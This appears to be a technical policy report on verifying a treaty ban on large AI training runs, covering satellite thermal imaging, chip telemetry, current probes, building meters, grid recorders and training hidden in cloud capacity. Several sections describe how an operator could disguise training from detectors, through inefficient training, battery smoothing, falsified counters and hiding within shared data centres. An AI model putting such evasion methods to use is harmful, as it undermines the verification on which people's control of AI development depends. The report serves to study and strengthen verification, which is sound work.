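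An analyst could reasonably report that a site had not run near full load on the days observed if they had months of clear midnight images, still fans in every optical image, no plumes in cold weather and a record of how the same site looked when it was running. The analyst could not rule out short runs between images or a small part of the site running throughout. The judgement would be much firmer if the owner removed the cooling units and disconnected the transformers in the open, because ordinary optical images would show the missing equipment and reinstalling it would take weeks or months.

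## Why heat and power use do not reveal training

Heat and power use can show that a site is running, but they do little to help verify a ban on training that still allows inference. Training and inference draw similar amounts of power, and the feature that best separates them, a rise and fall in power about once a second, is too fast for a satellite to record. Cryptocurrency mines and supercomputers give off much the same steady heat as AI data centers, and a large part of modern training consists of inference.

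### Similar power for both jobs

Two jobs that draw the same power give off the same heat, so they look the same to a thermal camera. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the power needs of training and inference (answering requests) "comparable". *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual chips ten times a second over 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference. In both kinds of run, heavier work raised a chip's power until it neared the chip's limit, and beyond that point extra work only made the run longer.

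*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power use of whole servers at an American government laboratory. Each server had four H100s and could draw at most 3.52 kilowatts. Under a heavy stream of requests, a server's power levelled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts. Sixteen of the same servers training an image generator together drew 12 to 48 kilowatts, or 0.75 to 3 kilowatts each.

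Studies disagree on whether training or inference draws more power. When Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate whole sites, a site running only training peaked at 73% of its rated power and one running only inference at 80%. But in earlier measurements from cloud data centres, which they cite, training clusters came within about 3% of their power limit, while inference clusters stayed about 21% below theirs. Even if inference always drew a fifth less, an analyst could not use the difference to tell the two apart, because estimates of IT power are often wrong by more than that.

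Total power use still sets an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done. At roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day per megawatt, a site that used 1 MW for a month could have performed only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It could not have completed a 10^25 FLOP run by itself unless its chips were several times more efficient than today's.

### Steady loads and daily cycles

Training and inference can have different patterns of power use over hours and days. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for days or months. Mughees and colleagues cite Llama 3 405B, trained on 16,000 H100s, and compare such a run to a large factory with constant demand, at least in hourly figures. Inference depends on when people ask for answers, so its load varies with the time of day and the day of the week.

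Engineers who look at shorter periods describe the opposite pattern. CIGRE USNC's *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (2025), a briefing for power engineers, calls power use highly variable in training and less so in inference, apparently referring to swings of a few seconds.

The daily cycle in load at a busy inference site may be small. In *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026), a simulated inference site had an average load of 92% of its peak. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models training as a constant load with random variation of 8% either way, and calls this an idealisation. Months of meter readings could separate a regular 8% cycle from random variation of the same size, but this would be hard to do with one or two satellite images a day. If a chiller's exhaust is 15°C warmer than the surrounding air and its fans run at constant speed,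 an 8% fall in load cools the exhaust by about 1.2°C, while the air itself may cool by 10°C between noon and midnight.

An inference site with more spare capacity should have a larger daily cycle. Vercellino and colleagues simulated two sites minute by minute for a year. One, rated at 10 MW, ran training and fine-tuning jobs, with timing based on records from an AI laboratory in Shanghai. The other, rated at 1 MW, answered coding and chat requests, with timing based on Microsoft's cloud. The inference load rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. But the training site also had a daily cycle, because people submitted more jobs after 8 a.m., with peaks after 4 p.m. At 80% use both cycles faded, because few servers were ever free.

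| Average share of servers in use | Training site: average power, % of rating | Training site: peak ÷ average | Inference site: average power, % of rating | Inference site: peak ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 2.56 | 26 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 36 | 2.06 | 39 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 47 | 1.54 | 53 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 59 | 1.24 | 66 | 1.21 |

At 40% use or more, the ratio of peak to average power is almost the same at the two sites. The simulated training site ran many small jobs, so it resembles a research group's shared cluster more than a single frontier run, whose power use would be steadier. But most proposals allow training by many small teams, and a verifier would have to distinguish it from both inference and a prohibited run.

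Much inference can run at any hour. A company has good reason to summarise an archive of documents or label a large data set at night, when its chips would otherwise be idle. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests, a server working through a large batch drew about 2.8 kilowatts, the same as one handling a heavy stream of live requests. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) notes that the power of chips and servers stays high even when they are doing little visible work, which makes quiet hours look busier than they are. Some sites also run both training and inference, either because one company fills its quiet hours with training or because a cloud provider has many customers.

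Measured records of a whole site's power use are rare because companies treat them as business secrets. One exception is the Greater London Authority's *Data Centre Profiles*, updated in July 2026, which gives the half-hourly load of data centres in and around London since January 2023 as a share of each site's booked capacity. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* analysed the records of 96 sites up to April 2026. Load at the largest sites became high and jagged from November 2025, and the article attributes this to model training. Its main evidence is that Nebius, a cloud company, switched on several thousand new Nvidia chips at a site in Surrey that month.

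That reading is weak. Half-hourly averages hide second-to-second swings, so a large training run should look flat in this data. Nebius also rents its chips to customers, who may use them for either job. The article attributes other features of the same data to heatwaves, operators booking more capacity than they used, and a rush to show demand around a regulatory deadline in March 2026. Computer Weekly could separate these causes only because it knew about the weather, the rules and the opening dates. UK Power Networks, the grid operator that holds the meter readings, sorted the sites into company-owned and shared data centres using their addresses and other public data, rather than the shape of their load. A satellite analyst would have far fewer readings and would have to infer load from temperature.

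### Why a satellite misses the training cadence

Training and inference differ most clearly in how their power use changes from second to second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how the chips in a large training run all compute together and then all exchange results, which takes less power. In the paper's model, this cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and power is about 30% lower during the exchange. Inference has no comparable cycle, because requests of different lengths keep starting and finishing. A suitable power meter at the site could detect the training cycle, but a thermal satellite could not.

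Satellites take images too rarely. An observer needs at least two measurements per cycle to recognise it, which here means an image every half second. SatVu plans to take 20 images a day, or one every 72 minutes on average, which is more than 8,000 times too slow.

The other is that cooling equipment smooths out the heat. Everything between the chips and the outdoor coils or towers takes time to warm and cool. Engineers describe the delay with a time constant, τ, the time a surface needs to complete about 63% of its response to a sudden change in heat. If power rises and falls smoothly with a period T, the share of the swing that remains in the surface temperature is:

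share remaining = 1 ÷ √(1 + (2πτ/T)²)

With a time constant of five minutes and a period of one second, 2πτ/T is 2π × 300 ≈ 1,885, so the swing shrinks by a factor of about 1,900. If the exhaust is again 15°C warmer than the air at full power, a lasting 30% fall in power would cool it by 4.5°C, but a 30% swing every second would change it by only about 0.002°C. Landsat is accurate to about 3°C.

The five-minute time constant is an assumption, and the true figure will vary with the design. Five minutes is roughly right for a 100 MW site whose cooling loop holds 700 tonnes of water that warms by 10°C as it passes the chips. A time constant of 30 seconds would not change the conclusion, because the swing would still shrink by a factor of about 190, to roughly 0.02°C. A satellite that filmed the site for a minute would solve the problem of infrequent images, but the cooling water would still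 smooth out the swing.

Slower changes in power use show up more clearly in the exhaust temperature. Operators of large runs regularly pause to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Mughees and colleagues report that these pauses can cut a site's power within seconds from near full load towards an idle level of 20–25%. If a pause lasted 30 seconds, the exhaust in the example would cool by about 1°C. A sharp thermal camera might record that, but a single image would not show why the site was slightly cooler. An analyst would need a long series of images, minutes apart, to see that the pauses came at regular intervals.

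### Other users that look the same

A steady load at full power is common outside AI. Cryptocurrency miners run specialised chips that guess numbers until one meets a set condition, and they earn more the longer the chips run, day or night. Mines can also be as large as AI data centres. Mughees and colleagues list 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 in which cryptocurrency sites abruptly shed more than 100 MW of load each.

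SatVu (2025) presented its thermal image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine as a view of activity inside a "major U.S. data centre". Optical images may help distinguish some mines from AI data centres, because many mines use simple air cooling and so look different from buildings full of liquid-cooled AI chips, but thermal images add little to this.

Cryptocurrency miners can prove what their computers are doing. Scher and Thiergart point out that the numbers miners find are quick to check but would be very hard to produce without the computing. A state could therefore support a claim that a site is a mine by handing over the site's results. This would need the state's cooperation, and no similar proof is ready for most other kinds of computing.

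Scientific supercomputers are harder to distinguish from AI sites, because many of them now contain the same chips. Vercellino and colleagues ran their tests on Kestrel, a research machine with 2,314 servers that have only ordinary processors and 156 that have H100s. Its users can switch between physics simulations and AI training without changing anything outside the building. Kestrel has only 624 H100s, but users of a machine a hundred times larger could do the same. Simulations may also run for weeks at steady power, as training does.

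Even an ordinary data centre may have a flat power load. The CIGRE USNC briefing describes the load of traditional data centres as typically constant, while *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes it as rising and falling with users' daily activity. Both are probably right about some sites, so a flat load is weak evidence that a site runs AI, and even weaker evidence that it trains AI.

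### Training that consists mostly of inference

Training can include inference. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers, which is inference, and learning from the grades those answers receive. Generating the answers often takes most of the time.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier measurements in which generating answers took about 70%, 85% or more than 90% of each training step. In the paper's own smaller tests, it took 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer answers. For answers of up to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating them took up to 70% of computing resources.

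*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the chip time used in a complete project that adapted existing models to Cantonese. In the main reinforcement-learning stage, generating answers took 81% of each step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. This stage used 1,697 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), and three other training stages used 327 combined, so the project spent roughly 70% of its chip time on inference. In an earlier, much shorter stage, generation took only 37% and 23% of the time for the two models, so the share varies widely. It would also be lower for a model trained from scratch, because the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text, generates no answers.

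Even a verifier who could recognise inference perfectly would see inference for most of a typical reinforcement-learning run. Gholipour and colleagues note that developers use the same software to generate training answers as to serve customers. The two jobs do differ in some ways. In training, for example, a few slow answers can hold up the whole step and leave other chips idle.

This waiting could in principle produce a rhythm slow enough for thermal cameras to detect. A step for the larger Cantonese model took about 15 minutes, and a surface with a five-minute time constant would keep about 43% of a temperature swing with that period. If all the chips at a large site moved together between generating and learning, and the two phases drew clearly different power, an image every seven minutes for several hours might show the rhythm, but no announced satellite system would provide that. Developers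 are also removing the rhythm because idle chips waste money. *CTRL* (2026), for instance, describes a system that runs both phases on the same chips at the same time.

Reinforcement learning also makes it unclear which operations count as training, and better sensors would not solve that problem. Suppose a run uses 10^24 FLOP, 85% of them to generate answers. The run reaches the ban threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues if a treaty counts every operation, but stays well below it, at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, if the treaty counts only the operations that adjust the weights. Counting everything seems the safer rule, but inspectors would then have to decide which of a company's inference belongs to training. Developers can also train on answers that a model originally generated for customers, so some inference may become part of training only after the chips have performed it.

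### Site design, network links and known laboratories

An analyst could reasonably object that a site's design and owner often make its purpose obvious. Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026) write in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* that companies commonly build AI data centres for either training or inference. Bashir and colleagues describe a few dozen training sites of hundreds of megawatts to 10 GW, and hundreds of inference sites in the hundreds of megawatts. Vercellino and colleagues add that inference sites are often in or near cities so that users get quick replies. A remote campus of several gigawatts is therefore more likely to be for training than a 100 MW building outside a large city.

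This is useful evidence of what a company planned when it built a site, but much weaker evidence of what the site is doing under an agreement that bans training. The owners of the big training campuses would switch them to inference, as the agreement allowed, and a campus that complied would look the same as one that did not. Colossus 1 shows that a site can change users without its layout changing much. xAI built it and Anthropic now rents all of it, and an observer cannot tell from the buildings how Anthropic divides the chips between training and inference.

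Network links are a better guide than layout, because training needs much more traffic between chips than inference does. But the cables run inside the halls or underground, so an outside observer cannot see how fast they are or which chips they join. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on whether limits on such links would work as intended.

The objection is most persuasive for a site that belongs to a leading AI laboratory, contains new chips and runs at a steady high load for weeks. Without any agreement, most analysts would conclude that the laboratory is probably training a model there, and they would often be right. But most of their confidence would come from knowing who owns the site, and little from the heat. Suppose that 90% of prohibited runs would produce a steady load for several weeks, and that 50% of lawful busy AI sites would too.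 A steady load is then 1.8 times as likely at a violating site. A government that initially thought a violation 50% likely would raise its estimate to 64% after observing a steady load. If its initial estimate were 5%, which is more realistic for a site under an agreement that most states obey, it would rise to about 9%.

A state that expected outsiders to monitor its power use could also alter it. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify chip activity from power use when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the verifier. They suggest that an operator could disguise differences in how hard chips work by training less efficiently, perhaps at 20% extra cost, which a government could easily afford. They are more optimistic about monitoring with the state's cooperation. Inspectors would briefly see the code while a site ran its approved jobs, record the power and network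 readings, and later check for deviations from them. Scher and Thiergart think this method could be ready in less than two years, but it depends on sensors at the site.

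## How close a sensor must be to detect training

An instrument can detect training from power use if it is close enough to the chips and samples fast enough. The signal weakens farther from the chips. Other jobs in the building dilute it, batteries may smooth it out, and the grid's generators absorb most of what is left. The table lists five places where a verifier could measure.

| Position | What the sensor measures | Readings | Whose permission it needs |
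|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip | Built-in counters for power, temperature, memory and traffic | 1 a second | The operator's, and counters that the operator cannot falsify |
| On the chip's power cable | Current flowing into one chip | 200,000 to 10 million a second | The operator's, at every chip measured |
| At the building's supply | Total power | At least 2 a second | The operator's or the electricity company's |
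| Elsewhere on the grid | Voltage and frequency | Tens a second | Nobody's at the site, but the sensor must be on the same grid |
| In orbit | Heat of the cooling equipment | Up to 20 images a day planned | Nobody's |

Satellites cannot follow the training cadence, and the four positions on the ground differ greatly in what they can detect.

### On the chip and its power cable

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that software can read with almost no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, inference and other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. A program trained on labelled examples identified with 98.2% accuracy whether a 30-second window contained training. One reading a second is too slow to follow the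 cadence of training, but the program did not depend on the cadence because it had nine different measurements of each chip.

The researchers then ran five rounds of disguising training and retraining the program to recognise the disguises. Against the hardest disguises, the program's accuracy was 43% to 87% before it was trained on examples of them and 100% afterwards. Disguise was least effective for jobs that ran on several chips at once, of which the program detected at least 99.6%. This result is more relevant to large training runs, although no test used more than eight chips.

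The program wrongly flagged about 3% of windows that contained no training, so a chip doing only lawful work would trigger nearly 90 false alarms a day. A verifier would therefore have to combine many windows before acting. A bigger weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the counters and could report made-up values. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that their method needs tamper-protected counters, signed transmission of the readings, and monitoring software that the operator cannot replace.

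A probe clamped around a chip's power cable avoids that problem, because the verifier owns it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put one on the cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a noticeable drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights, which happens because memory speed limits that step.

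Disguising the training lowered accuracy here too. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four methods of disguise, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested each method against a program that had learned from the other three. The program caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the methods, but only 48% to 88% of that hidden by the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp note that the probe needs physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

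Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach that Scher and Thiergart had proposed, in which a program learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. A program that instead learns what forbidden work looks like may miss training that an operator disguises in a new way. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, with inference and idle time as the declared work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise that were absent from the data it had learned from. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, the shortest of them about five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds.

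The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is low for one chip, but a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when alarms came from many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips together. Nobody has tested this on a large cluster.

The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. If the recordings leave out something lawful, the program raises constant alarms, and the verifier soon notices. If they contain training, the program may treat it as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson suggests running a known training job to check that the monitor responds. This test exposes some of these failures but not all.

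### Following the cadence at the building's supply

A single meter at the building's supply can cover thousands of chips, but its readings combine the power use of every job in the building. Kimpson and colleagues expect such a meter to take about ten readings a second, one-millionth as many as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. To detect training, the meter would have to rely on the cadence, the drop in power each time the chips stop computing to exchange results.

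They had no measurements from a large site, so they simulated them. They took their model of training power from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which based it on published measurements of chips and data centres. In the model, the chips compute for 55% to 80% of each cycle and exchange results for the rest, and the cycle length varies by about 10% from one cycle to the next.

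Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the simulated pace of training, because every step of a real run waits for its slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested network link can change the pace for anything from seconds to hours. In the simulated site, one large run used 90% of the AI chips' peak power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the other 10%. For comparison, they simulated lawful sites that kept the small runs but replaced the large run with inference.

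The drift makes the cadence hard to detect. In a spectrum, which shows how strongly power varies at each frequency, a perfectly regular cadence would appear as a sharp line. A drifting cadence smears that line across many frequencies. The detector follows the line as it moves, with a method that researchers developed for sonar and later used to search for gravitational waves:

1. It cuts a five-minute record into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds.
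2. In each segment it measures how strongly power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, and compares each with the median of the 23.
3. It finds the best path through the segments, choosing one frequency in each, with a penalty for every step up or down.
4. It raises an alarm if the path's score is above a threshold that only 1% of the records from simulated lawful sites exceed.

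The score is:

score = (1/36) × maximum over all paths of [sum of ln(strength ÷ median) − number of steps moved]

A frequency 20 times as strong as the median adds 3 to the sum, and moving one step (a sixteenth of a cycle per second) subtracts 1, so following a strong line as it drifts increases the sum. Inference produces scattered peaks, and joining them would subtract more than they add.

When operators made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the cadence did not drift, but only 59% under slight drift and 23% under moderate drift.

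The meter can be modest. It has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average over at most half a second. The second limit follows from the share of a swing that survives averaging:

share remaining = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

Here f is the number of cycles a second and τ is the averaging time in seconds. At one cycle a second, averaging over half a second keeps 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second keeps none, because every reading contains one whole cycle. In the simulations, one-second averaging cut detection to 32%, and taking only one reading a second cut it to 33%. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter has no filter that removes fast changes. With a sharp filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

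Many of the records electricity companies already keep fall short of this. Control-room systems, for example, typically update every one to five seconds, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a study from a US government laboratory. But a suitable meter would not be unusual or expensive.

### The cost of hiding the cadence

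Kimpson and colleagues also considered an operator who knew exactly how the tracker worked and altered the training run to defeat it. They tried eight kinds of alteration at 46 settings, and the tracker detected at least 95% of five-minute records in 43 of them. The most effective alteration they found hid training in up to 73% of records.

A large run lasts for days, however, so the verifier gets many chances to detect it. For each five-minute record, the researchers calculated the probability p that a lawful site would score at least as high, and multiplied a running total by 1 ÷ (2√p). A p of 1% multiplies the total by 5, and a p of 50% multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. Five records in a row with a p of 1% trigger it in 25 minutes, and two are enough if their scores are extreme. At a lawful site the total does not grow on average, so the verifier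 can watch indefinitely without accumulating false alarms.

Against the strongest disguise, this test detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Most of the remaining 13% would probably have gone undetected however long the verifier watched. The disguise made training less efficient without slowing the chips, so the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. Another disguise required 267% more computing, and within six hours the test had detected every run that used it.

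At a site with computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips, a 93% learning penalty would lengthen a 10^26 FLOP run from about 17 days to 33. An operator who accepted that delay would still face a risk of detection much higher than the 31% chance that seven random inspections a year would have reached a hidden Soviet nuclear test. That risk seems enough to deter most cheating if the figures hold at full scale, but they may not, because the learning penalty comes from training a very small model on one chip.

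The simulation is also in doubt because Ko and Zhu could not test their model against a whole site's records, and Kimpson and colleagues did not check the inference model they devised against measurements. The meter detects training only by its rhythm, and some lawful inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm. So may the circuits that manage a chip's power.

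A computing rhythm can reach the grid connection of a real site. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of grid records in which the Virginia utility Dominion found a data-centre load cycling about 0.4 times a second, which engineers had first mistaken for a fault in the grid's stability. This is weaker evidence about training, because Kimpson and colleagues found that one chip's power management oscillated at a similar rate, 0.31 to 0.45 times a second. A synchronised job is still the likelier cause, because those oscillations should mostly cancel out across thousands of independent chips.

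Detecting a run does not show how large it is, which matters if an agreement allows small runs. Total energy might seem to settle this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared computing could escape even a perfect energy meter. In simplified form, their limit is:

hidden operations ≤ energy that the declared work might or might not have used ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

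The numerator is large because the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which can be measured with an outside meter. For Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst-case limit was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so metering could rule out very little. A deliberate attempt to match the expected energy hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% only when the verifier could also rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions. If these percentages applied to a site with 100,000 H100e, 41% would be 41,000 H100e and 5.9% would be 5,900.

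### Batteries that steady the load

Lawful operators have their own reason to remove the cadence from their power draw, because a large site whose load rises and falls every second can disturb the grid. Electricity companies have begun to limit such swings. Southern Company, in the south-eastern United States, caps them at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, according to Cheerla. Chatterjee and colleagues list a 25 MW limit from the American Transmission Company and a rule from the Texas grid operator against repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds.

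A 1 GW site whose power draw swings by 30% would have to remove about 97% of the swing to meet a 10 MW limit. It could do this with batteries or other storage that charge while the chips exchange results and discharge while they compute. For a 100 MW site with a 30 MW swing each second, the storage would have to hold only about 2 kilowatt-hours, less than many home batteries do. The expense comes from equipment that can handle tens of megawatts and from the wear of more than 80,000 cycles a day.

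Storage like this can hide training from a grid-side meter even when nobody intends it to. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage, but they tested power supplies that suppressed a narrow band of frequencies around the cadence. Halving the swing barely affected detection, but suppressing at least 90% of it at about one cycle a second cut detection to between 45% and 63%. Batteries that work across all frequencies would probably reduce detection further. A steady load would not be suspicious if grid rules required it.

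If batteries hide the rhythm of a training run's power draw from an outside meter, the verifier can place a meter closer to the chips. A meter between the batteries and the chips would record the full rhythm, and so would one on the batteries, because they have to charge and discharge in time with it. If the storage is inside the server racks, the meter has to go there too. The closer the meter is to the chips, the more cooperation it needs from the operator. An agreement would have to guarantee that cooperation, for example by requiring operators to declare their storage and allow a meter between it and the chips.

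### Recorders elsewhere on the grid

A sensor on the public grid could in principle detect the cadence of a site's power use without the operator's permission. When a large load rises, the generators on the grid slow down very slightly, and the frequency of the alternating current falls throughout the grid. Voltage changes too, mostly near the site.

Many electricity companies have phasor measurement units, which usually report voltage, current and frequency 30 to 120 times a second. That is fast enough to measure the training cadence, which falls within the range of 0.1 to 2 cycles a second where Chatterjee and colleagues consider the units highly effective. They are less reliable for faster swings. In October 2024, a unit at a cryptocurrency mine in Texas recorded a 25 MW swing at about 7.5 cycles a second, while a faster recorder at the same site measured 50 MW at about 23 cycles a second.

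American utilities will probably soon have more disturbance recorders at data centres. Albustami and colleagues report that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, now calls for them. A verifier could use the data if the observed state shared them, but an unwilling state would not, and its utilities could alter the records.

The remaining option is recorders on ordinary low-voltage supplies, some of which plug into a wall outlet. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026) uses one network of these, FNET/GridEye, whose synchronised sensors across North America record frequency and voltage. Such networks can detect very large events from far away. When about 3 GW of data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power in July 2026, home sensors made by Ting registered the change thousands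 of miles away.

The training cadence is a much weaker signal. In that event the frequency rose from 60 to about 60.092 cycles a second, according to Mughees and colleagues. Their formula for how fast frequency changes after a sudden change in load can be adapted to a regular cycle:

frequency swing = power swing × 60 ÷ (2 × H × S × 2πf)

S is the capacity of the running generators, H is their inertia constant (the energy stored in their rotation, measured in seconds), and f is the cadence of the load swings. If a 1 GW site's load swung by 300 MW once a second on a grid with 500 GW of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the grid frequency would swing by about 0.0007 cycles a second, less than a hundredth of the change in July. If batteries cut the load swing to 10 MW, the frequency would swing by about 0.00002 cycles a second.

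A rhythm this faint might still emerge from a long record, just as the tracker adds up weak evidence over a day. The estimate also treats the grid as a single rigid machine, but real grids can amplify some rhythms. Groups of distant generators swing against each other at particular frequencies, mostly between 0.1 and 1 cycle a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) points out that training steps lasting one to ten seconds fall in exactly this range and can set off oscillations across an entire grid. *Forced oscillation source localization from generator measurements* (2023) describes a sustained oscillation that instruments recorded across thousands of kilometres of the eastern American grid on 11 January 2019, and treats finding the source of such an oscillation as a hard problem.

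A distant recorder could not easily measure the size of the site either. In *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads*, Ko and Zhu (2026) simulated several large loads on two test grids and found that the effect depended on the swing's frequency and the load's location. A moderate swing at a sensitive point can therefore produce the same reading as a large one elsewhere. Mughees and colleagues add that where data centres are close together, even an operator with instruments at the grid connection usually cannot tell which site is responsible. Dominion traced one oscillation, at 14.7 cycles a second, to a single campus, but it used its own network of instruments, and the campus owner confirmed that backup-power equipment had caused the oscillation.

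Slowly sampled data may still be useful when several sites work on one job. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes an index that measures how closely the loads at several substations rise and fall together. With four substations, the index would be 25% if the loads varied independently and would approach 100% as they moved in step. The method needs no examples of training, but it does require readings from the utility's control room. Loads may also move together for other reasons, such as hot weather.

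A recorder also has to be on the same alternating-current grid as the site. Texas and the eastern United States run separate grids, so an outlet in Dallas would not show the cadence of a site in Virginia. To monitor a country with its own grid, a verifier would need a recorder inside that country, perhaps at an embassy. Whether it would detect anything is an open question. Researchers could help answer it with a simple experiment, placing recorders at several distances from a large site whose owner supplied its training schedule and battery records, then checking whether the cadence appeared at the right times. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

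## Training inside commercial cloud capacity

Many AI developers train on rented chips, so a prohibited run could take place inside a large, openly declared data centre whose other customers are doing lawful work. An analyst would have no hidden building to find, and even the owner of the chips might not know about the run.

### Who owns the building, the chips and the job

Several companies often share one data centre. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, for example, Crusoe built the site, Oracle supplies the chips and OpenAI runs its jobs on them. At other sites one company does all three. In a third arrangement, called colocation, a landlord provides space, power and cooling to many tenants who bring their own servers. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth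 of global computing capacity, and that landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are.

An outsider can often identify a building's owner from its design. The owner of the chips is harder to identify, and the customer is harder still, because the building looks the same from outside no matter who rents the chips. Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a site, its analysts sometimes don't know who uses it or how much of it they use, because these contracts are often secret. Its entry for Google's Omaha site names Google as the owner of the chips but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Outsiders know that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 only because the companies involved said so.

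### A prohibited run in a tenth of a site

At 35% utilisation, Omaha's 199,000 H100e would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 8.4 days. A tenth of its chips would take about 84 days, which is close to the 100 days or so that *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives as the typical training time for a frontier model.

The training run need not change anything visible from outside. If it used the whole site, the site would be busy for about a week, as successful commercial sites usually are. If it used a tenth of the site, those chips would draw about 24 MW of the site's 237 MW. Chips that had been processing customers' requests would draw about the same power when training. Even if they had been idle, the site's power would rise by less than 10%, too little to detect with an outside estimate.

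The problem gets worse as lawful capacity grows, because a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of it. Completing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 16,700 H100e. Omaha had about 88,000 H100e until its third building opened around the end of June 2026, and Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028.

Epoch AI estimates that the 15.7 GW in its database is 46% of world capacity. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the world total would be about 34 million H100e. The uncertainty in the coverage estimate alone gives a range of 20 to 52 million.

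| Capacity | H100e | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Omaha, early 2026 | 88,000 | 19% |
| Omaha, now | 199,000 | 8.4% |
| Omaha, projected for 2028 | 904,000 | 1.8% |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1.1% |
| World, rough estimate | 34 million | 0.05% |

A training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need about 170 H100-equivalents for 100 days, which is less than a thousandth of Omaha's computing capacity.

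Baker and colleagues treat accounting for how known data centres are used as a separate task from showing that a state has no hidden ones. Satellites can help find hidden sites, but even a search that found every data centre in a country would not show what customers had used them for.

### Renting across borders

Satellites can show which country a data centre is in, but an agreement would bind states and the companies they control, and those companies may use data centres abroad. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have been renting the same chips in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal from December 2025 in which Tencent gained access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. That is roughly 34,000 H100e, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. Alibaba and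 ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. The Carnegie Endowment stresses that such arrangements were neither secret nor illegal under American law at the time.

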